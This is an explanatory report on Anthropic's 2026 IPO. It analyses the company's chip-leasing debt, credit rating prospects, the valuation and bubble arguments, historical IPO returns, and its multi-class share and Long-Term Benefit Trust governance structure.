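Anthropic can give Broadcom notes instead of paying rent, but it can't draw the notes in cash. They carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic breaches its obligations, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter, Rijo reported. At the lower rate, $1 billion of rent would become a debt of about $1.56 billion after five years. Deferring rent this way would help a company through a brief cash shortage, but the growing debt would make a long shortage much worse.

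The chip-leasing companies are special purpose vehicles, which exist only to own particular assets. Each one borrows money from investors, buys chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the investors. The debt doesn't appear as an ordinary loan to Anthropic, but Anthropic still has to pay the rent.

The first vehicle offered investors two kinds of debt. Broadcom guarantees the senior debt, which pays 5.75% interest. About $4.4 billion of junior debt depends on Anthropic's ability to pay, and investors wanted about 8.5% interest on it, according to 许's *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, which cites the Financial Times.

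Banks announced the second vehicle on 26 October, according to EconoTimes' *Banks Announce $63 Billion Financing Arrangement for Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026) describes an earlier plan for $60 billion, with $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt. Anthropic was offering the investment firm Blackstone a yield of more than 10% to take part, according to a social media post cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Offers Blackstone Over 10% Yield on a Junk-Rated Chip Deal* (2026). The post is weak evidence for the exact rate, though a higher rate would make sense with four times as much junior debt to sell.

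Lenders have shown the same caution toward smaller projects. In October, the debt offered for a $5 billion Anthropic-backed project in Norway came with high interest rates and a clause about credit ratings. In *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) took these terms as a sign that lenders were nervous.

### The expected junk rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The best rating is AAA, followed by AA, A, BBB, BB and so on down to D, for borrowers that have failed to pay. Plus and minus signs mark smaller steps. Ratings of BBB− or higher are "investment grade". Lower ratings are "speculative grade", commonly called junk, though most companies rated BB pay their debts.

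Anthropic already has one such rating. In June 2026 KBRA, one of the smaller agencies, rated it BB+, one step below investment grade, but the rating stayed private until October. KBRA received revenue and adjusted profit figures but no free cash flow figures, and it used a "risk score" in place of a full financial model. Anthropic has since raised $117 billion and published detailed accounts, but its commitments have also grown.

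None of the three agencies that matter most to lenders, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, had published a rating by 23 November, so the talk of junk is still a forecast. It comes mainly from people who might lend the money. That day, three days after the offering closed, the Wall Street Journal reported that managers of large bond funds expected a rating in the BB range. They worried about the size of the commitments and whether Anthropic would generate enough cash to meet them, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (2026). Blackstone, which had earlier expected investment grade, told its investors in October that a junk rating was possible, EconoTimes' *FT* (2026) reported. Lenders earn more when a borrower is seen as risky, but they lose money if they misjudge the risk, so their view deserves some weight.

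*OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bankers have been pressing for an investment-grade rating. They have a reasonable case, because Anthropic has far more cash than debt. CFi.CN reported that Tony Trzcinka, a bond manager at Impax Asset Management, said the balance sheet supported investment grade at the current level of debt. But he thought the result would depend on how the agencies viewed the future payments, the company's short history and its circular dealings with suppliers. Unlike Anthropic, SpaceX promised in its prospectus to maintain an investment-grade rating. It received one from all three agencies and sold $25 billion of bonds in June.

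A junk rating would raise Anthropic's interest costs, but probably not by enough to threaten the company. Each extra percentage point of interest on $18 billion of junior debt costs $180 million a year, about a quarter of one percent of the computing bill due in the first twelve months. The bank credit line would also become slightly less convenient, because Anthropic can drop some of the line's guarantees and restrictions only if two of the three large agencies rate it investment grade.

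The smaller choice of lenders matters more. Investors hold about $8.6 trillion of investment-grade corporate bonds, and many life insurers and pension funds can buy little or nothing below that grade. A company borrowing $5 billion can easily do without those insurers and funds, but Anthropic may want to borrow many times that. Without them, it would rely more on private lenders such as Blackstone, new shares, and guarantees from Broadcom.

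## Whether the company is worth $1.5 trillion

The $83 share price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, fully diluted. For investors who bought at that price to earn an ordinary return, Anthropic needs to make a profit of about $100 billion a year by around 2031. Only a handful of companies have ever earned that much, and Anthropic made an operating loss in its latest quarter. But its sales could grow far more slowly than they have so far and still be large enough to produce that profit. The price therefore looks high but not absurd, and much of the disagreement is about how much of its revenue Anthropic will be able to keep as profit.

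### Working backwards from the price

A value of $1.5 trillion is about 22 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. It is about 43 times the $35.3 billion in revenue from the past four quarters, as Shao (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's third quarter results*, and 11 times the $136 billion that Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2027.

Nvidia traded at 24 times sales in May, according to Randewich's analysis for Reuters. That multiple probably uses sales Nvidia has already made, and the matching figure for Anthropic is 43. Nvidia also keeps a large part of its sales as profit. Anthropic looks slightly cheaper than Nvidia if its multiple of 22 is used instead. In August, The Next Web's *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch* made a similar argument for a price of $2 trillion.

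Anthropic's way of counting revenue also makes the multiple look lower. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic records the whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost. OpenAI records only what it keeps, according to 赵's *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”* (2026). If the cloud companies kept a fifth of these payments, for example, Anthropic's multiple would be 24 under OpenAI's method.

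Because shareholders ultimately depend on profit, it is more useful to ask how much profit would justify the price:

1. An investor who wants 10% a year, roughly what American shares have returned over the long run, needs $1.5 trillion to become $2.42 trillion after five years.
2. Suppose other investors will then pay 25 times yearly profit, a plausible price for a large company that is still growing well. Anthropic needs a profit of $97 billion.
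3. If it keeps 25 cents of each dollar of sales after tax, it needs revenue of $387 billion a year, 5.7 times the third-quarter pace.

Each row below changes one of these assumptions.

| Assumption | Yearly profit needed | Revenue needed at a 25% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% return, five years, 25 times profit | **$97 billion** | **$387 billion** |
| 7% return | $84 billion | $337 billion |
| 15% return | $121 billion | $483 billion |
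| 35 times profit | $69 billion | $276 billion |
| 15 times profit | $161 billion | $644 billion |
| 2% more shares every year | $107 billion | $427 billion |
| Ten years instead of five | $156 billion | $622 billion |
| Buying at $121, the price on 3 December | $141 billion | $564 billion |

The future multiple matters most and is the hardest to predict, because it depends on how fast investors in 2031 will expect Anthropic to grow.

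The revenue target is more attainable than it looks. To reach $387 billion, Anthropic would have to grow about 42% a year, or add an extra $4 billion of quarterly revenue every quarter for five years. It added $5.4 billion in the third quarter, when people complained that it was slowing down. Keeping a quarter of the revenue as profit is harder. Jay Ritter told Shao that a valuation above $1.4 trillion requires a path to at least $100 billion a year in after-tax profit, which would put Anthropic alongside Alphabet, Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft.

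The research firm Melius expects Anthropic's long-run earnings to exceed $5 a share, with an operating margin above 30%, according to TMTPost's *Melius给予Anthropic“买入”评级，目标价155美元*. With 18 billion shares, earnings of $5 a share would total $90 billion, close to the figure in the first row. At 25 times those earnings, a share would cost $125. If the stock took five years to reach that price, someone who bought at $83 would earn about 8.5% a year, while someone who bought at $121 would earn less than 1% a year.

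Rolfes (2026), of the research firm PitchBook, was much stricter in *The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, published in June. He calculated that the $965 billion valuation from May required $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, in 2030. Scaled up to $1.5 trillion, that becomes $187 billion to $210 billion. His requirement is stricter mainly because he assumes a 12% return and growth of only 3% a year after 2030, which amounts to paying about 11 times cash flow at that point instead of 25 times profit. A multiple of 11 is too low if Anthropic is still growing quickly in 2031, while 25 is too high if it has become an ordinary large company by then.

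In his June model, Rolfes also linked Anthropic's value to its computing costs. To be worth $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion, the company had to have at least 55 cents of each dollar of revenue left after paying for computing. It had 42 cents left in the third quarter, a margin that Rolfes matched with a value of $550 billion to $875 billion. By his model, buyers in November paid for margins that Anthropic hadn't yet reached.

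### The case for the price

Most analysts who have begun covering Anthropic think the shares are worth more than $83. Pierre Ferragu of New Street Research started before the listing, according to Baystreet.ca's *Anthropic’s Stock Receives Buy Rating Ahead Of IPO*, and others followed within days. The price targets below from Wedbush, Canaccord Genuity and Needham come from Chittum (2026), *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’*.

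| Firm | Reported by | Price target | Fully diluted value at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Street | 17 November | $105 | $1.9 trillion |
| Melius | 19 November | $155 | $2.8 trillion |
| Wedbush | 23 November | $120 | $2.2 trillion |
| Canaccord Genuity | 24 November | $135 | $2.4 trillion |
| Needham | 25 November | $150 | $2.7 trillion |
| Baird | 1 December | About $124 | $2.2 trillion |

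By 1 December, at least a dozen analysts recommended buying the shares, three were neutral and none recommended selling, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). Analysts seldom tell clients to sell, so these ratings are weaker support than they seem. Analysts at underwriting banks usually wait a few weeks after an IPO before publishing, so further favourable ratings will probably follow. Price targets also go out of date quickly, and by 3 December the shares had closed above New Street's and Wedbush's.

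Supporters of the valuation point mainly to growth. Scott Berg of Needham called the shares a "generational opportunity" below the offer price and said that no company of this size had ever grown so fast. Goldman Sachs, which led the share sale, forecasts revenue of about $52 billion in 2026 and $136 billion in 2027. Its 2026 forecast implies fourth-quarter revenue of about $19 billion, only 11% more than in the third quarter. Revenue would then have to grow by about 25% every quarter to reach $136 billion in 2027, so the forecast depends on growth speeding up again.

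The price also depends on the years after that. In August Reuters described a 2028 revenue forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion as the basis of the valuation, according to Euronext's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast*. Ferragu expects revenue of more than $500 billion in 2030, Seyfferth (2026) reported in *New Street empfiehlt Anthropic-Aktie mit Kursziel 105 Dollar*. Even so, his target was only 27% above the $83 offer price, so the offer price already included a great deal of growth.

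Wedbush's analysts point out that businesses have only begun to adopt AI and that the potential market includes a large share of the world's office work. Rob Oliver of Baird adds that Anthropic is popular with business customers, who adopt its new models quickly. So far, very high spending by existing customers supports both arguments.

Anthropic's gross margin is also a reason for optimism about profit. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz put it at 85%, Shao reported. This margin deducts only the cost of serving customers, while Rolfes's 42 cents is what remains after all computing costs, including those of training new models. Anthropic therefore makes a lot of money on each answer Claude gives, but spends most of it on training new models. If training costs one day grow more slowly than sales, profits could rise very fast. However, Anthropic may never be able to slow its spending on training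 without losing customers to a rival with a better model.

The most ambitious argument is that AI will speed up its own development. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's production code by June, according to Rolfes, and more than 90% in September, according to Infobae's report on an October filing. If Claude can take over much of the research too, Anthropic could improve its models faster without its costs rising as fast. Melius expects research spending to shrink as a share of revenue. Anthropic benefited from being first with Claude Code, and Campbell Hutcheson, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, told Shao that it can be rational to pay extra for computing to reach a new capability first.

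However, OpenAI and Google also use AI to write code and do research. If all three companies speed up equally, the benefit may go mostly to customers, who would get better models at lower prices. Anthropic may also choose to go slower. Dario Amodei wrote at the end of November that the company had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model until January. MarketWatch reported that Ygal Arounian of Wedbush expected no material effect on revenue unless the delay grew longer.

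### The case against it

Before the listing, Ken Fisher, the founder of Fisher Investments, warned people to think twice about buying in the IPO or soon after it, saying that better chances to buy often come much later (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). His advice is more about timing than valuation. So far both sides can claim to have been right, since buyers who waited could pay less than $83 within a week, but the price rose to around $120 soon afterwards.

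Will Hobbs, chief investment officer of the British wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, called the price "too rich for our tastes." He mentioned unknowns such as the size of the market and Anthropic's moats, the barriers that stop rivals from taking its customers.

Falling prices make Anthropic's ability to fend off competitors a real worry. The price of its tokens had dropped to a record low by mid-October, according to an index that 赵 cites. In another dataset, businesses' spending on AI was flat at best even though they used more of it. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that some customers have set spending limits or started mixing in cheaper Chinese models. Lower prices won't hurt Anthropic if customers respond by using Claude much more, but they will if customers give Claude only the hardest tasks and send the rest to an open model, which anyone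 can download and run.

The slowdown in growth fits this account. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 33% a month from the end of 2025 to July, then by only 3% to 7% a month in August and September, according to estimates by the financial blog ZeroHedge that 赵 cites. The estimates are rough because they depend on how Anthropic calculated its run rate of $65 billion in July. Growth of 3.4% a month is 49% a year, faster than the 42% a year in the first row of the table, but it would be difficult to sustain until 2031. In October, The Information's *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?* suggested that the company had waited too long to go public, since investors would have paid more before the slowdown.

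Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses rose by 77% in the third quarter, much faster than revenue. Phillips (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part* that the company's sales will also have to be much higher to cover its $900 billion of commitments before shareholders get anything.

Ken Mahoney, who runs Mahoney Asset Management, advised against buying because too much about the company is unknown. Chittum reported that Mahoney cited a Financial Times column's estimate that Anthropic needs over $600 billion of yearly revenue to earn an adequate return on its commitments. That is more than one and a half times the $387 billion above. A company with lower sales could still justify the share price if its margins were very high, but the commitments put Anthropic's margins at risk.

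### The market in the autumn of 2026

Anthropic sold its shares while technology stocks were falling. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell by 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. According to Reuters, investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. The PHLX index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

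Professional investors were selling too. In November fund managers reduced their net overweight position in technology, the amount by which they favour it over other sectors, from 37% to 12%. It was the largest monthly cut since 2006, according to a Bank of America survey cited in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the IPO after allegations about his personal conduct, Tangermann reported, and there was talk of closer scrutiny of the industry's compliance with export laws. Huang was back as chief executive by 23 November. Nvidia's shares rallied on the news but lost momentum the next day, according to Chittum.

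The Nasdaq Composite fell again on 4 December to 24,187, according to Xinhua, slightly below its close on 5 November. The poor market probably explains part of the gap between the $2 trillion that Anthropic's backers had hoped for in August and the $1.5 trillion it got. It can't explain the later rise in Anthropic's shares, because the index barely changed over that period.

### How to tell whether it is a bubble

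Gary Gensler, a former head of the SEC, told CNN in the week of the IPO that "it's already a bubble," pointing to the money going into AI infrastructure. People often call any price they think is too high a bubble, which makes the claim impossible to check. Under a stricter definition, buyers in a bubble pay far more than future profits can justify, mostly because they expect to resell at a higher price.

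On this definition, whether the price is a bubble depends on Anthropic's future profits. Those who called it one will have been right about Anthropic if the company earns less than $50 billion in 2031 and its shares are still below $83. They will have been wrong if it earns around $100 billion, even if the shares halve in the meantime. Facebook's shares, for example, fell to 54% below their offer price within four months of its 2012 IPO, then recovered the following year once the company had learned to make money from advertising on phones.

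Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and former finance professor, looks for four early signs of a bubble, which he calls the four horsemen: overvaluation, bubble beliefs, inflows of new money, and issuance (companies selling new shares). In January he thought issuance was missing. In November he told Lichtenberg that all four were basically present and put the chance of an AI bubble in American shares at 70%.

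Issuance is worth watching because managers know their companies better than outsiders do and like to sell shares when the price is high. The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s IPO adds to warning signs of an AI bubble* (2026) draws on the same idea. But Lamont's figure of $2.4 trillion of net issuance in the year to 12 November gives an exaggerated impression, because it includes SpaceX's entire market value of $2.2 trillion. SpaceX sold at most about $86 billion of shares. Without SpaceX, net issuance was $192 billion, or about 0.25% of the market's value. That is still a change from the previous year, when companies bought back more shares than they issued.

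Lamont acknowledges this weakness, and also that companies may be selling shares because they need money for data centres. Anthropic fits that explanation fairly well, since it sold more shares instead of pushing for the highest price, and its founders sold less than $2 billion of theirs. Lamont says that the market may be overvalued but is "not absurdly overvalued". He said that he would be surer of a bubble if Anthropic's IPO succeeded and hundreds of smaller companies followed, at about five a week. Anthropic's IPO has succeeded, but a wave of smaller IPOs would be a much better sign of a mania, because small companies with little revenue can usually sell shares only when investors have stopped being careful.

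### How earlier IPOs turned out

The last great wave of IPOs came in 1999 and 2000. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2025) counts 856 in those two years. The companies' shares rose by an average of 65% on their first day, compared with 17% for Anthropic's. Investors who bought at the first day's close had lost an average of 53% three years later. Many of these companies had hardly any sales, so their resemblance to Anthropic is limited.

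The returns for Ritter's other groups are less gloomy. All returns below cover the three years after the first day's close, and sales are in 2024 dollars.

| Companies going public | Number | Average return | Compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1980–2023 | 9,181 | +19% | 20 points worse |
| Sales of $1 billion or more | 835 | +32% | 2 points worse |
| Unprofitable, sales above $100 million | 1,011 | +27% | 2 points worse |
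| Unprofitable technology companies, sales above $100 million, without 1999–2000 | 417 | +41% | 11 points better |
| All, 1999–2000 | 856 | −53% | 32 points worse |

IPOs are usually poor investments, mostly because of small companies. Companies with large sales have roughly kept up with the market, even when they were losing money. The fourth row describes Anthropic best, but it leaves out the two worst years, which investors in 1999 couldn't have known to avoid. Individual results also varied widely. Among companies with sales of at least $100 million, 47% lost money for their shareholders over three years, while about 9% of them more than tripled their shareholders' money.

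Companies that went public at very high prices relative to their sales have done worse. Shao reported that only 14 of 4,110 IPOs between 1980 and 2024 valued the company at more than 40 times its previous year's sales. Charles Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* (2026) reports that companies above that multiple trailed the market by 15.4% over three years. There were so few of them that one or two great successes could have changed the average substantially.

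Anthropic may not belong in this group. The multiple of 43 is based on its fully diluted value, but Ritter's tables use only existing shares. On that basis, Anthropic was valued at 31 times its sales at the offer price and 36 times at the first close.

At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic is too large to repeat the rise of Google, which enthusiasts like to mention. Google was worth $28 billion after its first day of trading in 2004 and is worth more than $4 trillion now. The same percentage gain would make Anthropic worth over $200 trillion, more than the whole world produces in a year. Its size limits how much its shareholders can gain, but they can still lose their whole investment.

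### What the orders and the share price can tell us

The large order book shows that many funds were happy to own Anthropic at $83, but not what the average investor thought, because funds that considered the price too high didn't order. The share price on the exchange has a similar bias for now. Pessimists can bet against a company by borrowing its shares and selling them, but most of Anthropic's shares are locked up, so there are fewer to borrow.

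A higher share price helps the business because Anthropic can raise the same amount by selling fewer new shares. At $121, it could raise $10 billion by selling about 83 million shares, compared with 120 million at $83. Optimism that raises the share price therefore makes the company's commitments a little safer, which partly justifies the optimism.

The price has been too unstable to be much use as a measure of what Anthropic is worth. Between 25 November and 3 December, the profit Anthropic would need in 2031 to give investors a 10% return rose from about $97 billion to $141 billion, although the company had published no new accounts. Fourth-quarter revenue will be better evidence. If it is well below $19 billion, Anthropic will find it hard to reach Goldman's forecast for 2027 and the profits needed to justify the current price.

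## Who controls Anthropic

Investors who bought shares in Anthropic's public offering have very little say in how the company is run. They paid $93.5 billion and got about 6% of the general vote, which covers matters such as shareholder proposals and some of the board seats. The seven co-founders can decide almost every shareholder vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses most of the directors. Anthropic warned in its filing that holders of the public's shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

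### Five classes of shares

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
| F | The Founder LLC, a company that the co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
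| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

After the offering, there were roughly 9 billion Class A shares, judging by the total of 13.2 billion shares and the known holdings of Class N. The public had bought about an eighth of the Class A shares. The seven founders own about 240 million shares each, or 1.8% of the company, so together they own less than 13%.

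If Amazon sold its Class N stake to an investment fund, the shares would normally become Class A, and the fund would get votes that Amazon never had. Every other Class A share's vote would then count for slightly less, but the founders would keep their 50.1%.

### Electing the seven directors

The board supervises the managers and can replace the chief executive. The general vote elects three of the board's seven members. As of September, these were to be Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei (the board's chair) and a third person whom Anthropic had not yet named, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. The trust elects the other four in a separate vote, so the founders' majority of the general vote doesn't give them a majority of the board.

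Zinner reported that one of the trust's four board seats requires an additional approval. The trust's directors are a majority of the board if all four seats are filled, but they can only tie if one is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), found that under the charter in force before the IPO, the chief executive broke ties as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the new charter kept this rule, anyone who can refuse the approval can take away the trust's majority and give the deciding vote to Dario Amodei, the chief executive.

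Jay Kreps, whom Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had elected to the company's board, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The trust's three were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, who had been a White House official under Donald Trump.

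### The founders' 50.1%

The members of the Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how the Class F share votes. Four founders who together own about 7% of Anthropic can therefore decide the general vote, even if the other three and every public shareholder disagree.

The Class F share always has 50.1% of the combined Class A and Class F vote. If the Class A shares have 499 votes, the Class F share has 501. If Anthropic sells enough new shares to raise the Class A total to 998, the Class F share's votes rise to 1,002. New shares reduce the founders' percentage of the profits, as they do everyone else's, but not their percentage of the vote. This protection matters a lot to the founders because Anthropic may need to sell many more shares to pay for computing.

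The founders can also vote their own Class A shares, which bring their total to about 59% when they all agree. Rijo found in the exhibits to the filing that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities. These extra votes make no difference while most of the founders agree, but they could if the founders split.

A founder with 240 million shares who gave away 98% of them would keep 4.8 million, worth about $398 million at the offer price, and would still have one of the seven votes in the LLC. If all seven founders did this, they would together own about 0.25% of Anthropic and still control 50.1% of the general vote. The example is plausible because each founder has pledged to give away 80%.

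According to Ya Libnan, a founder can lose their place in the LLC by selling too many shares, quitting, or being removed by the company for "cause". A founder's death also ends their membership. Based on the 98% figure, founders apparently have to keep only about 2% of their shares.

If no majority of the remaining founders agrees, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if six founders divide three to three over a shareholder proposal and 60% of the Class A votes are in favour, 60% of the Class F votes also count in favour and the proposal passes. While the Class F share exists, public shareholders could therefore decide the result only when the founders are deadlocked.

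The Class F share ends once the LLC has had fewer than three of the founders in it for 90 days. Reuters' September report, based on an early copy of the filing, mentioned founders "or their successors". If successors count, control through the share could last well beyond the founders' careers.

### The trust and its trustees

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 and gave it the right to elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors to have a reason to balance profit against the public benefit when a decision could affect people far outside Anthropic. Shareholders normally elect directors, and most shareholders care mainly about returns. Trustees who own no shares have less reason to put returns first.

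Four of the trust's five seats were filled at the time of the IPO. Lichtenberg names the trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to help manage GiveWell, which assesses charities.
- Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank, the Center for a New American Security.
- Ben Bernanke, an economist and Nobel laureate, led the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment in July.
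- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. He joined in October, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. They serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. Before appointing a trustee, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, so at least one founder will know of an appointment in advance, but the notice requirement doesn't give the committee the power to block it.

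Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' careers in health, security, economics and physics support his view, although Anthropic lists expertise in AI safety as one of the qualifications for the job.

The trustees' main power is to elect and remove their four directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they do not approve Claude's rules or individual products. They can give advice, and earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for matching safeguards to its models' capabilities, provided for consulting them on changes. The charter that applied before the IPO also required Anthropic to warn them before certain major steps, such as transferring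 a sufficiently capable model to someone else. A warning gives the trustees time to ask their directors to stop the step.

### How others can overrule the trust

Critics have long questioned whether the trust's powers are secure. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that a large enough majority of shareholders could apparently change or abolish the trust without the trustees' consent. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, outsiders could not judge this "failsafe" without knowing how large the majority had to be and who controlled the votes.

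The charter in force in October didn't contain such a rule. It allowed the trust's share to become an ordinary one only if both the trust and a large majority of several classes of shareholders consented. From this, loops concluded that any way of dissolving the trust against its will must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

The IPO added a check through the Class E shares. Business Standard reported in *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) that Anthropic planned to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate matters. Popular AI describes these votes as covering specified protections. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

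How much this weakens the trust depends on how many employees have to agree. If the founders needed only a bare majority, they might get it fairly easily from people who work for them and own company shares. A requirement of, say, nine in ten would protect the trust unless nearly the whole staff turned against it. Employees could also side with the trustees. Many joined because of Anthropic's stated mission, and their own class of shares lets them act on it without threatening to resign.

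Employees can influence who runs a company even without a vote. In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent used their legal power to fire Sam Altman, but they took him back after nearly all of the company's 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026).

### Three possible conflicts

Suppose the trustees want to delay a new model and the founders want to release it. The trustees can't order a delay, so they have to work through the board. If their four directors agree with them, those four can outvote the other three, and can dismiss the chief executive if he refuses to comply. But directors have to use their own judgement, and some might side with the founders. The trustees could replace those directors, though perhaps not before the release.

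An empty trust seat would make a delay even harder, because a tied board can't overrule the managers, and the chief executive may have the casting vote. Even if the board voted for the delay, the founders might still prevail if they could win over enough employees. The trustees' formal majority gives them a good chance of stopping a release, but only if they act early and keep their seats filled.

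If the founders want a delay and the trustees don't, the founders are in a stronger position because they manage the company. They also don't need to ask the public shareholders, who had no vote when Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model until January.

A hostile investor who bought every share that Anthropic sold in the public offering on the exchange would have about 6% of the general vote. Buying every Class A share would cost more than $1 trillion at the price on 3 December and still give the investor only 49.9%. The founders could also refuse to sell their own shares. Even if the founders later deadlocked, the investor could win at most the three directors that the general vote elects.

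Gaining influence over a few people would be far easier than buying enough shares to control Anthropic. Four founders control the Class F share, and three trustees are a majority of the present trust. Anthropic has considered what would happen if someone who didn't accept the company's mission obtained the trust's share. The directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the public benefit, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another reprint from Reuters. That is some protection, but directors chosen by a hostile owner would have a lot of freedom to interpret those provisions.

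If four of the founders left, the Class F share would survive because three would remain, and any two of those three could direct it. Those two would own less than 4% of Anthropic, or about 0.7% after giving away 80% of their shares. Power would become much more concentrated without anyone buying a share or changing a rule.

If a fifth founder then left and nobody took their place, the Class F share would end after 90 days, and the Class A holders would elect three directors without the founders' extra votes. The board would also split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only some of its members each year. Companies once used this structure to resist hostile takeovers. The trust would still elect four directors, because its share has no expiry date. The end of the founders' control would therefore help the trustees more than the public, and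 Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

### What the law requires

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and Delaware law lets its directors decide how to balance profit against the company's purpose and the interests of the people it affects. A decision meets the legal standard if the directors are informed, have no personal interest in it, and reach a result that a person of sound judgement could approve. Directors could probably justify either releasing a risky but profitable model or holding it back, if they had considered the matter properly.

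Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, and they can combine their holdings to meet the threshold. At the offer price, $2 million bought about 24,100 Anthropic shares. A fund could easily own that many, and a group of individuals might, but winning would be difficult because the directors have so much discretion. Customers and the public can't sue under this law, even though it requires directors to consider them. They would have to use other laws, such as those on product safety.

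Delaware also requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its purpose. People can criticise the report, but the state doesn't require an outsider to check it.

Anthropic's purpose can change. Its 2021 charter described the purpose as "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026). Later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware's ordinary rules, both the board and the shareholders must approve a charter amendment, so neither the founders, who hold a majority of the general vote, nor the trust's directors could rewrite the purpose without the other's agreement. This requirement probably protects the purpose better than the threat of a lawsuit.

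Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules because the trust can elect most of its board. Controlled companies don't need a majority of independent directors or have to leave decisions on pay and nominations to independent directors, but they still need an independent audit committee. KSL reports that Anthropic uses the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating and governance committee, where she couldn't otherwise serve.

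### Meta, Palantir and the New York Times

Founders of technology companies often keep control after selling shares to the public, usually by owning shares with extra votes. Anthropic's arrangement differs in who has control and how they can lose it.

| Company | Who has control | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | His shares carry ten votes each, giving him a majority with about 13% of the company |
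| Palantir | Its three founders | A special class adjusts its votes to keep them just below 50% |
| New York Times | The Ochs-Sulzberger family | Its class of shares elects about 70% of the board |
| Anthropic | Seven founders and the trust | The founders have 50.1% of the general vote, and the trust elects four of seven directors |

Palantir is the closest model for the Class F share. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* drew the comparison in September, when Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve the plan. In both companies, a special class of shares automatically gains votes as the number of other shares grows. Anthropic's founders have slightly more power over the general vote than Palantir's, but an outside trust picks most of Anthropic's board, and Palantir has no such trust.

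Zuckerberg's votes are attached to his shares, so he would eventually lose control if he gave the shares away. In 2016 Facebook (now Meta) proposed issuing new non-voting shares so that he could give away stock and keep control. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017. Anthropic's founders avoided the same conflict by separating their votes from their shares before the IPO.

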